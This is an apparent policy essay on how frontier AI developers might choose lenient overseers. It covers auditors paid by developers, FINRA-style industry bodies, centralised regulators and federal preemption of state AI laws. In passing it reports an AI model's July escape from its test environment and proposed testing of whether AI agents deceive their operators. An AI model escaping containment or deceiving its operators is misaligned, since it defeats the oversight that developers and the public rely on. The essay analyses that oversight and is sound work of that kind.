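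| Outcome | How it comes about | Effect on arbitrage |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Countries keep different rules and tolerate some avoidance | Companies keep considerable room to exploit differences |
| International harmonisation | Differences become costly, so governments agree on common rules | Little room remains, but the common rule may be weak |
| Unilateral imposition | Companies adopt one large market's strict rule everywhere | The strictest rule applies in practice |
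| Global fragmentation | Countries insist on their own rules, and companies build separate products or leave | Companies must satisfy each market separately |

After the EU required USB-C charging ports, Apple adopted them worldwide because making one kind of phone was cheaper than making two. This is an example of unilateral imposition. An AI developer might likewise apply an EU-required safety test to the model it releases worldwide, since it has to run the test only once, but it can also launch later in Europe. Lancieri's 2025 paper describes the underlying trade-off as one between arbitrage and fragmentation. A government that closes every loophole may end up with a separate and more expensive market.

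Lancieri and colleagues expected regulation to be fragmented, with cooperation where it was beneficial. They thought President Trump's January 2025 order, which cut back earlier AI safety measures, might draw companies to the United States. But most of the leading developers were already there.

Events since then only partly fit the forecast. CSIS finds that American states and the EU have converged on safety frameworks and risk assessments, though they still disagree about which models and dangers to cover. The US government then caused a sharper split in June 2026, when it barred people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and Fable. It did so for security reasons, and the split did not come from a company seeking lighter rules.

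### Where banking and derivatives mislead

Rosen could compare more than 2,000 changes of supervisor because there were thousands of banks. There are only five leading American AI developers, too few for a comparable study, and if one withdrew, CAISI would lose a fifth of its agreements. But a developer's public break with a tester would attract far more attention than a small bank's change of charter.

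An AI developer can't leave its overseer as easily as the banking comparison suggests. A bank can change its charter and keep its customers, but an AI developer's duties usually depend on where it sells its models. A developer that moved from San Francisco to Texas, or even to Singapore, would still come under the EU's AI Act if it offered its model in Europe. California defines a frontier developer by how much computing power it uses in training, regardless of where it is headquartered.

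The comparison with derivatives is misleading in a similar way. A developer that sold its model through a London subsidiary, as swap dealers did with their trades, would still have customers in New York and Brussels. The comparison works better for definitions that a developer can influence, such as "extensive" internal use or a closed model.

Territorial rules also provide less protection when a developer uses a model only internally. Customers make it hard for developers to leave California or Europe, but an internal model has no sales to tie it to a place. A developer might eventually run its most capable internal systems in whichever country had the weakest oversight, though moving the computers and staff would be expensive and no developer is known to have done so.

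The comparison with banking also understates the consequences of letting AI developers choose their overseers. A bank that leaves the OCC gets another supervisor, but a developer that declines a voluntary test may have no outside tester.

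## Auditors and self-regulatory bodies paid by the firms they check

Under a law that requires outside audits, a developer can no longer go without a tester. But a developer that hires its own auditor can choose its overseer more freely than any bank can. It needs nobody's approval to pick an auditor it likes, pay it directly and replace it the next year.

An auditor also has more to lose from an unhappy client than a public agency does. When Chase Manhattan left the OCC, the agency lost 2 percent of its budget. An auditor whose only clients were two of the five leading American developers, each paying the same fees, would lose half its income if one of them left.

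Suppose an auditor has two clients that each pay $10 million a year, and a critical report has a 50 percent chance of driving a client away. An honest report costs the auditor an expected $5 million a year. If the auditor writes a lenient report and somebody exposes it, the auditor loses both clients, worth $20 million a year. Leniency is therefore more profitable unless the chance of exposure is above 25 percent. An auditor with ten such clients would have $100 million a year at stake, and the threshold would fall to 5 percent. This calculation leaves out professional pride and the fear of lawsuits, which also encourage honesty, but it suggests that reputation is a stronger check on auditors with many clients, and there are few frontier developers to audit.

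Legislators can respond by licensing several auditors and letting them compete under supervision, or by making every developer join a single body.

### Audits in Illinois and California

Ramzanali and Lenhart note that the Illinois audit duty leaves the hiring to the developer, so the developer chooses and pays its own auditor. The developer also decides whether to rehire the auditor, which may matter more to the auditor than anything the state does.

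Under California's SB 813, the state will designate and oversee the organisations that verify AI risks. The 2025 version of the bill gave this job to the attorney general, who could revoke a designation if, for example, the organisation lost its independence from the industry. Developers could choose whether to seek certification and from which organisation, and certification gave them a defence in some lawsuits.

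If the law only requires AI developers to hire an independent auditor, they can choose the most lenient firm that qualifies as independent. Requiring auditors to be designated by the state raises the minimum standard to that of the weakest organisation the state will accept. This improvement depends on the state being able to recognise weak auditors and willing to remove them.

### Licensed private regulators

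SB 813 resembles a proposal in Ball (2025), *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that promoted the California bill. The proposal works as follows:

1. A government commission licenses private bodies that have technical credibility and are independent of the industry.
2. A developer may opt in to certification by one of these bodies, which sets safety and security standards and audits the developer once a year.
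3. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's model cannot sue the developer for damages.
4. The private body can withdraw a developer's protection if the developer breaks the standards.
5. The commission can revoke the private body's licence if the body has been negligent, for example by ignoring violations.

The protection doesn't cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also doesn't cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as an escape from a test environment.

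Ball wants several private bodies so that they can try different methods and keep costs down, but recognises that developers might choose the most lenient. To guard against this, the commission can revoke a lenient body's licence if a model from a company it certified causes a major harm. The other companies it certified then lose their protection too, even if they did nothing wrong, so companies have a reason to avoid a body known to be lax.

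*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a compulsory version, which Hadfield developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In these "regulatory markets", the government sets the result it wants and private regulators compete to find ways of achieving it. For example, the government might decide that a model must not make it easier for a terrorist group to develop a biological weapon than existing tools already do. A licensed private regulator would work out how to test for this and test its clients' models. Developers would face penalties if they failed to hire a licensed regulator or to stay in good standing with one.

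Hadfield's main argument is that nobody yet knows how to test AI models well, and that a market for private regulators could attract investors and skilled staff to the problem, which a government budget probably would not do. She accepts that private regulators would want to please their clients, but points out that a regulator that missed the government's targets could lose its licence and its whole market. Its competitors would also have a reason to report it.

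| Design | Must a developer take part? | Who picks the overseer? | What happens to a lax overseer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | No | The developer | It can lose its licence, and all its clients then lose their legal protection |
| Hadfield | Yes | The developer | It can lose its licence, and with it all its clients |

Both proposals rely on the government noticing laxity before a disaster, which is hard when disasters are rare. If good oversight left a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year and lax oversight left a 2 percent chance, ten years would pass without a catastrophe 90 percent of the time under good oversight (0.99^10) and 82 percent under lax oversight (0.98^10). The government could learn very little from a quiet decade about which private regulator was doing its job. Outcome targets work much better for common failures, such as accidents involving self-driving cars, which Hadfield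 also discusses.

The government must also be willing to revoke a licence. Hadfield thinks the threat is credible because clients could move to another regulator, but the auditing of large companies gives some reason for doubt. Arthur Andersen, one of the five biggest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after a conviction in the Enron scandal that the Supreme Court later overturned. In 2005 KPMG, one of the remaining four, admitted that it had sold fraudulent tax shelters. Prosecutors agreed not to try the firm if it paid $456 million and accepted an outside monitor. Many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of leaving large companies with only three auditors. A market with five main clients might support two or three private regulators at most.

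### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there that could cause serious pollution had to submit regular reports from private environmental auditors, whom they chose and paid themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a test of another arrangement, which the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator.

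The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. Roughly half of them, chosen at random, came under new rules:

- the plant got an auditor at random instead of choosing one;
- the auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund;
- other engineers measured the pollution again at a random sample of plants to check the auditor's figures;
- in the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles such as soot and dust. Independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

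Auditors working under the new rules were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered, rather than the skill or character of particular auditors. Plants under the new rules cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions.

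This is strong evidence, because the plants that came under the new rules were chosen at random. But Duflo and colleagues changed several things together, so the results can't show how much assigning auditors at random would achieve without the central fund or the repeat measurements. Measuring soot from a chimney a second time is also much easier than repeating a judgement about whether a developer's safety plan is adequate.

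A legislature could still copy most of the arrangement for AI. Developers would pay into a fund, a public body would assign auditors at random, and another team would repeat a sample of the tests. The main obstacle is probably the shortage of qualified auditors, since random assignment does little if only two firms can do the work and one of them used to advise the developer.

### Credit ratings after Fitch grew

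Competition between auditors might improve their work even if the firms they audit pay them, because customers could learn to trust the stricter auditors. Credit rating agencies offer a partial test. They grade how likely a company is to repay its bonds, and that company usually pays for the grade. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated this business in the United States, but a third agency, Fitch, grew quickly from the late 1990s.

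Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, compared industries where Fitch had gained more business with industries where it had gained less. Where Fitch had grown more, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded, and less useful for predicting which companies would default. Becker and Milbourn's explanation is that an agency protects its reputation for the sake of future profits, and competition weakens this incentive by reducing those profits.

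Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) disputed this finding, arguing that Fitch may have grown in industries that differed in other ways. After accounting for those differences, they found no evidence that competition had inflated ratings.

A new competitor can also improve ratings if someone other than the rated firm pays it. Xia (2014) studied Egan-Jones, a small agency paid by investors, and found that S&P's ratings became more informative after Egan-Jones began to cover the same company. Investors lose money when a rating is too generous, so they have a reason to pay for strict ratings. The closest equivalent for AI might be insurers that had to cover the damage from an AI disaster, since a flattering audit would cost them money.

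The rating studies give weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, but both suggest that the number of auditors matters less than who pays them. Adding auditors is unlikely to help much while each one depends on the developer it checks.

### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the usual model for the other design, a single body with compulsory membership. It oversees American broker-dealers, the firms that buy and sell securities for customers, as a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a government supervisor. More than 3,000 member firms fund FINRA, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

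Hadfield notes that the 1938 law behind the system allowed for more than one self-regulatory body in this part of the market, but FINRA now has a monopoly, so a broker that finds it too strict cannot switch to a more lenient one. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and expulsion puts the firm out of the business.

The SEC must approve FINRA's rules, and it oversees how FINRA governs itself and treats its members. The two bodies divide enforcement between them. For example, FINRA requires firms to have a system for supervising their staff and acts against firms that lack one. The SEC can bring its own case if a broker breaks federal securities law.

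The Cato Institute (2026) recounts that Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975, after the industry's self-regulatory bodies had fallen short. The SEC gained more authority to change those bodies' rules, add its own and enforce federal law directly. An AI self-regulatory body might well similarly start with a lot of independence and lose it after the first serious failure.

### The proposals of 2026

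In June 2026 Google published a framework that adopted the FINRA structure for AI. On July 14 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, argued for it personally. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The new body would test for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of the year.

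Within days, news emerged that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that the regulator would answer to the SEC and give Silicon Valley and Wall Street a larger role in setting standards. The plan was partly a reaction to June's sudden export controls, which had annoyed the developers. It was unclear who would fund the regulator or how it would test models.

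*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) gives the most detailed design for a self-regulatory body. Mark Thomas first suggested such a body in an April article for Lawfare, which noted that every major developer except xAI already belonged to a voluntary association, the Frontier Model Forum. The forum has no legal authority or government supervisor.

| Feature | Hassabis | Treasury plan | Thomas |
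|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Voluntary testing at first, compulsory later | Unclear | Compulsory by law |
| Supervisor | The federal government | SEC | A Commerce Department agency built around CAISI |
| Money | The industry | Unclear | A charge on companies that supply computing power |
| Board | Mostly independent experts | Unclear | Independent members outnumber industry by two or three |

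### Thomas's design

Membership would cover any company with a model trained using at least 10^26 operations. The supervisor would set that threshold, because existing members might otherwise set it to suit themselves. The supervisor could also designate as a member any company that had plainly arranged its affairs to avoid joining. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would have no vote, and cloud companies could not offer a foreign model until the body had certified it.

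The developers would elect the board's industry members, so that no company owned a seat. A new independent member would need majority support from both the industry members and the sitting independent members, and the supervisor could veto the choice.

The supervisor would have to approve every rule. It could also ask the body for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate. Thomas thinks this threat is necessary because the industry would otherwise write one set of rules and stop.

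The body's staff would audit developers throughout a model's life, and models would have to pass safety tests even if only the developer's employees used them. This would fully cover internal use, which state laws cover only in part. The body would impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing, and the supervisor would impose large fines and suspensions. A developer could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court.

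Thomas estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each, far more than a civil service salary. The charge on computing would pay for them and make the body's income depend less on any single developer. It would also cover foreign and openly published models that run on American computers.

### Capture after the choice of overseer is gone

Compulsory membership in a self-regulatory body stops developers from shopping among auditors. A developer could avoid the body only by leaving the American market, staying below the membership threshold or persuading Congress to change the law. But developers that cannot leave still have a strong incentive to make the body lenient, and they would supply much of its expertise and some of its board members.

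FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry. When the two groups disagree, the vote is tied at 11 each if one public member sides with the industry, and the industry wins if two do. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, call this danger "composition drift", in which public members' conflicts of interest gradually shift the board's priorities. Thomas's appointment rule could make it worse, because on a board with ten industry members, five could block a strict candidate by withholding their support. Thomas wants independent members whom the industry respects, but the industry may be more likely to respect candidates who agree with it.

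FINRA's record is disputed. In an October 2026 analysis quoted by Ramzanali and Lenhart, Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stronger financial regulation, found "little evidence" that FINRA can adequately police brokers, even with the SEC behind it. The group warned that an AI version without a public agency as a backstop would be weaker still. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn 2026) reports a former FINRA enforcement chief's complaint that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay occasional fines than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it applied the label to none, although a consulting firm that advises on securities lawsuits identified at least 13 that seemed to deserve it.

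These examples are suggestive, but they don't show that a government agency would have done better. The Office of Thrift Supervision was a public body, and it was at least as lenient with Washington Mutual.

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader ...*, former Treasury official Graham Steele (2026) argues that a self-regulatory body could be one piece of AI regulation but never all of it, and warns against a system that benefits a few established companies at the public's expense. FINRA enforces securities laws that Congress has built up over nearly a century, but an AI body would begin with almost no federal law to enforce, so the industry would have much more influence over the rules.

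Nguyen and colleagues are more favourable to the idea but want to divide the work. They compare evaluators paid by the companies they evaluate to the credit rating agencies, which lost the public's trust in the 2008 crisis. They propose that funders outside the industry should pay to define what counts as safe, while developers pay for shared testing equipment. Research institutions and non-profits would run the evaluations. Any agreement would tie a developer's funding to access to its models, including unreleased ones, so that the developer could not quietly withdraw either. Like the central fund in Gujarat, this would make evaluators less dependent on the companies they evaluate.

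The same paper warns that a body that tested every frontier model before release would hold information of great value to foreign spies, a problem FINRA has never had. The AI body would also judge products in advance, whereas FINRA has very little to do with approving new investments. Experience with FINRA is therefore a limited guide to how well an AI body would do its main job.

A self-regulatory body for frontier AI also faces a constitutional problem, which Morgan (2026) of the Washington Legal Foundation raises in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*. American courts limit how much government power Congress can give a private organisation. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel the brokerage Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. Thomas tries to meet this objection by giving the supervisor the final word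 on rules and penalties. Firmer control by the supervisor makes the body more likely to survive a court challenge but less able to protect testing from political pressure.

Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, objected for other reasons. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), citing Business Insider, reports that he raised concerns in a phone call with President Trump in the week of August 17. He did not ask Trump to drop the plan, but argued that the people appointed to the body should share the president's light-touch approach. If that account is right, Zuckerberg was trying to influence the choice of regulators in case he could not avoid having one. A developer that succeeded would get lenient oversight without switching overseers, and so would all its competitors.

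### Where the plan stood in December 2026

The proposal was still under discussion in early September, when Constantin (2026) reported in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that both models under consideration would put the industry in charge. The administration also circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory body for frontier developers, but the effort stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On December 2, Ramzanali and Lenhart still listed the proposal among the ideas that policymakers and commentators had "floated".

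An executive order could have created only part of what Thomas describes. Thomas suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and protect it from antitrust claims. The government could then limit its AI purchases to companies that followed the agreed standards. But only Congress could make membership compulsory, and until it did, a developer willing to give up government contracts could stay out. The audit duty in Illinois will probably take effect before any national body starts operating.

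## Replacing many regulators with one

A single public regulator would stop developers from choosing their overseer. Compulsory membership of an industry body would do the same, but it would give the industry seats on the board. Supporters of a single regulator also expect it to cover any danger that separate agencies would miss, let the government's few experts work together, and give developers one set of duties to meet. Each of these benefits has a drawback, and the drawbacks depend heavily on what the single regulator replaces.

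### No choice, but no second look

Suppose three agencies set standards of 3, 5 and 8, with higher numbers being stricter, and a single regulator with a standard of 6 replaces them. This is an improvement if developers could previously choose their overseer, because they could choose the agency at 3. It is a step down if they had to satisfy all three, because they already had to meet the standard of 8. Merging agencies is therefore a good remedy when developers can choose their regulator, but a risky one when the agencies' jurisdictions overlap.

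A merged agency also has to catch more failures by itself. To match two independent agencies that each catch half of all failures, it would have to catch 75 percent.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what a second regulator can add. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. After the first crash, in October 2018, the FAA estimated that the fault behind it could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if left unfixed, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019. China grounded the aircraft the next day, European regulators on March 12, and the FAA on March 13. The Chinese and European regulators could act without the FAA's permission because each controlled its own airspace.

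A regulator can also become lax without a rival. Britain's Financial Services Authority replaced several financial regulators, and it was supervising Northern Rock when depositors rushed to withdraw their money in September 2007. The authority's own review found that it had supervised the bank poorly. Parliament split the authority's work between two new regulators in 2013.

### Pooled expertise, but one target for capture

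The shortage of expertise is probably the best argument for a single AI regulator, because so few people can test frontier models. Suppose a country has 45 qualified testers, and it takes 15 to examine one kind of danger properly. One agency could have full teams for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. If three agencies split the testers equally and each tried to cover all three dangers, each agency would have only five testers per danger.

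If one regulator replaces many, a developer needs to win over only that agency to influence its oversight. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort analysed this problem in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999). In their model, a government relies on regulators for information about a firm that the government cannot observe itself. A regulator may hide what it learns in return for a bribe, which could also stand for a future job or another favour. The government can keep the regulator honest by rewarding it for reporting, but the reward must be worth at least as much as the firm would pay for silence.

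A regulator that knows everything about a firm knows exactly how much its silence is worth to that firm. If two regulators each know only part, the value of either regulator's silence depends on what the other has found and will report. Neither can bargain as effectively with the firm, so the government can spend less to keep them honest.

Suppose a developer can release a model worth $100 million only if two faults stay hidden. If a single regulator finds both, the developer would pay it up to $100 million to stay silent. If regulator A finds one and regulator B finds the other, A's silence is worth nothing to the developer once the developer expects B to report. Even a small reward would then persuade A to report too.

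In the same example, splitting the regulators achieves little if the developer can buy off both in one deal, or if they agree to keep quiet together. For the split to help, each regulator must also learn something the other does not know, and the developer must be unable to drop either one. If both regulators are honest, the government gains nothing from separating them and has to pay for two agencies.

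AI testers share tools and recruit from the same few organisations, so they may fit these assumptions poorly. Regulators also need to share findings to catch problems, as in the case of Vineyard Bank, where the new supervisor did not know what the old ones had done. But sharing findings too early makes it easier for regulators to collude in hiding those problems. As a compromise, each could file its own report before seeing the other's.

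### No gaps, but one point of political control

An agency responsible for all of frontier AI can't blame another regulator when something goes wrong. It can still neglect a subject, but the legislature knows whom to question. But having one regulator also lets one politician weaken oversight of every danger at once. When the White House told CAISI in May 2026 to stop communicating with the public, the states and the British and European testers could continue their work.

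Congress has traditionally protected some agencies by giving them several commissioners, whom the president could dismiss only for a reason such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the FTC in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. In March 2025 President Trump removed both of the FTC's Democratic commissioners without giving such a reason. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. The Court let her removal stand while it considered her case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, and at the December 2025 hearing most of the justices seemed sympathetic to the president.

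The case bears on proposals for an independent AI agency. If the president's view of the Constitution is right, Congress cannot stop him from dismissing the officials who run an agency like the FTC, so copying the FTC's structure would not make an AI regulator independent. Having several federal agencies would not help much either, because one president could replace the heads of all of them. States, foreign governments and private testers would then be the main overseers outside the president's control, so the powers left to states would matter more.

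### One set of duties, but slower correction

The sponsors of the leading federal bill rely heavily on the argument for uniform rules. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Peters contrasts uniform national standards with "a fifty-state patchwork". Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute goes further in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), arguing that a federal framework is worth having only if it overrides state law, because a patchwork is costly and confusing.

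For frontier developers, the cost of duplicate paperwork seems modest. Even if each of the 50 states imposed duties that cost a developer $2 million a year, the total would be $100 million, a tiny share of a leading developer's revenue. The three existing state laws also follow one template. Uniform rules become much more valuable if states start making conflicting demands or if the laws reach small companies.

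Separate regulators can also correct each other's mistakes by trying different rules. Illinois added compulsory audits to the template California had used, and other legislatures can watch how the audits work. With one national rule, everybody has to wait for one agency or Congress to notice and fix a mistake.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a new official in the Commerce Department could raise that threshold but not lower it. If smaller models turned out to be dangerous, only Congress could extend the law to them. States could not fill the gap, because the bill would stop them from imposing new duties in its three subject areas on any AI developer, including those too small for the federal rules. If the official raised the threshold to 10^27, the federal rules would no longer cover a developer at 3 × 10^26,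 and California could not impose new duties on it in those areas.

### How a central supervisor treated European banks

The euro area offers a fairly direct test of whether a central supervisor is stricter than local ones. In November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) took over direct supervision of the largest banks, generally those with more than €30 billion in assets. National supervisors kept day-to-day responsibility for smaller banks.

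In *Supranational Supervision* (2022), Rainer Haselmann, Shikhar Singla and Vikrant Vig studied the change by comparing banks that had lent to the same company. Many banks use their own models to estimate how risky a loan is, and the estimate affects how much capital they must hold against it. Because the borrower was the same, a difference between the banks' estimates was more likely to reflect how their supervisors treated them.

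The ECB required banks to hold more capital for loans to the same company than national supervisors did. National supervisors had also favoured larger banks, and the ECB removed most of that advantage. A distant supervisor has less reason to protect a local employer or a national champion. In the United States, state examiners were likewise softer than federal ones, especially on large banks.

The change also had drawbacks. Banks' risk models became less informative under the ECB, perhaps because a central supervisor prefers standard methods and knows less about local conditions. Some of the riskiest lending moved to smaller banks, which national authorities still supervised. Companies that got most of their loans from ECB-supervised banks had lower sales, employment and investment. By contrast, well-capitalised American thrifts lent more to small businesses after Congress abolished the Office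 of Thrift Supervision.

The study is good evidence that centralising supervision can make it stricter, but the ECB had unusual advantages. European treaties protect it from political instructions, and it took over supervision just after a banking crisis, when it had a reputation to build. An AI agency under a minister or a cabinet secretary might be just as distant from local interests but much easier to influence. The movement of risky loans also suggests that a strict regulator for only the largest AI developers could push some dangerous work towards companies just below its threshold.

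### Why the EU centralised general-purpose models

The European Commission's original AI bill, published in 2021, relied mainly on national authorities because it regulated AI as a set of products with particular uses. General-purpose models did not fit that approach. The same model can be built into thousands of products in all 27 member states, and few national authorities could afford the staff to examine it. The final AI Act gives the Commission, acting through its AI Office, exclusive power to enforce the duties on developers of these models. According to the Act's preamble, this makes the best use of expertise gathered at EU level. Legislators also knew of the complaints about EU privacy law, under which Ireland's regulator leads on many of the largest technology companies.

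National authorities still supervise most AI products. Under the Act, a panel of independent scientists can formally alert the AI Office to a model that may pose a systemic risk, and a national authority can ask the Commission to use its powers in some cases. Neither can fine the developer if the Commission does nothing. The Commission also promotes Europe's AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States, which gives it reasons to hesitate.

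Since then the EU has moved further towards central control. The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the AI Office supervise many AI products built by the same company that made the underlying general-purpose model. One regulator would then oversee both the model and the product, such as a chatbot, and national authorities would lose their role in some cases where they might have provided a second check.

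### The American proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. For three years, it would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use the models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The sponsors described the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", and state attorneys general would have kept the power to enforce the federal version. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* adds that the draft would have established CAISI in law, making it harder for a president to close.

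Days later the government restricted Anthropic's models, which strengthened the case for a statute. LawAI, a legal research institute, complained that officials had used improvised and legally doubtful powers and denied the company due process. In July Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier part of their draft into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

| Proposal | Who would supervise | What states could still do | If the federal body is weak |
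|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | CAISI gets a basis in law | Enforce the federal duties and regulate use | State powers return after three years |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | A new Under Secretary in the Commerce Department | Enforce the federal duties and regulate use | The override has no end date |
| Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, October | NIST sets standards, with government and outside testers | Not settled, as there is no bill text | Not settled |

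The FRONTIER Act would centralise some functions much more than others. The Under Secretary would write the rules and license private verification organisations. Each of the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire one of these organisations. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the company's safety measures were adequate. By contrast, the state laws mostly require a developer to publish a plan and follow it.

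The incident rules would also be stricter in requiring developers to report a loss of control over a model even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the July escape from its test environment.

Enforcement would stay partly divided. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that state attorneys general could sign up to receive reports and could seek fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. These powers would be useful if the Justice Department did nothing. But a state's lawsuit would have to pause once the federal government sued over the same violation, and a lenient federal settlement might end it.

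The commerce secretary would be the only federal official who could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk; even the president could not. A verifier that found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary, who could suspend development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. The secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could ignore the advice.

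That rule would prevent improvised restrictions like those developers faced in June, and give developers hearings and access to a court. It would also leave no other federal regulator able to step in if the secretary failed to act. The regulator would have little independence whatever the outcome of *Trump v. Slaughter*, because the secretary appoints the Under Secretary and the president can dismiss the secretary at will.

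Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would rely more on checks before release. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) calls for independent audits to confirm that a model meets federal standards before release. Testing would continue afterwards. A committee aide quoted in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) suggested that national security experts should test for weapons risks, while outside testers might be better placed to check whether AI agents deceive their operators. The framework is therefore closer to one rule-maker with several examiners than to a single overseer, and it does not yet settle who would punish violations.

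Anthropic wants a stronger agency than the FINRA-style body Hassabis proposed, which would begin with voluntary reviews. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for an equivalent of the FAA that could block releases from the start. A developer could not escape such an agency by declining a test. The 737 MAX suggests that the power to block a product is not enough, since the FAA had that power but relied too much on the manufacturer. Critics told Axios that complicated certification could entrench the companies that can already afford it.

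Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency with a wider remit, to enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection. They argue that rules for a few frontier developers would not address problems in the cloud services, search engines and app stores through which AI reaches people. A broad agency would be less dependent on five AI companies and could notice connections that a testing centre would miss. But daily complaints about prices and privacy might lead it to neglect rare catastrophes.

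### Overriding state law with and without a federal standard

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Its effect depends on what Congress puts in place of the state rules.

| What Congress overrides | No federal standard | Federal standard of 3 | Federal standard of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All state rules on the subject | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Only state rules weaker than the federal one | 5 | 5 | 7 |

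When Congress overrides every state rule, the federal standard is a ceiling as well as a floor. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected to the June draft for this reason. Limiting the override to three years reduces the danger of a weak federal standard, although AI can change a lot in three years.

If Congress preempts state AI laws without setting a federal standard, developers are left with no duties on the subjects those laws covered. In 2025 the House voted to bar states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. By November, Republicans were trying again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). President Trump meanwhile called for "one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

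The executive branch then tried to weaken state laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main steps. Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC, with no Democratic commissioners left, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement that federal rules could implicitly override a law like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no power to do this.

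A government can weaken a state law this way without winning in court. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court had ruled. EPIC said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not be the only cause, since Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024. In Utah, a Republican's frontier AI bill failed in the state senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

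ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that other states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. The governor of Illinois signed the state's audit law in July. If the task force defeated these laws in court, they would be preempted with no federal standard to replace them, because no federal statute yet imposes similar duties on frontier developers.

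### After the November elections

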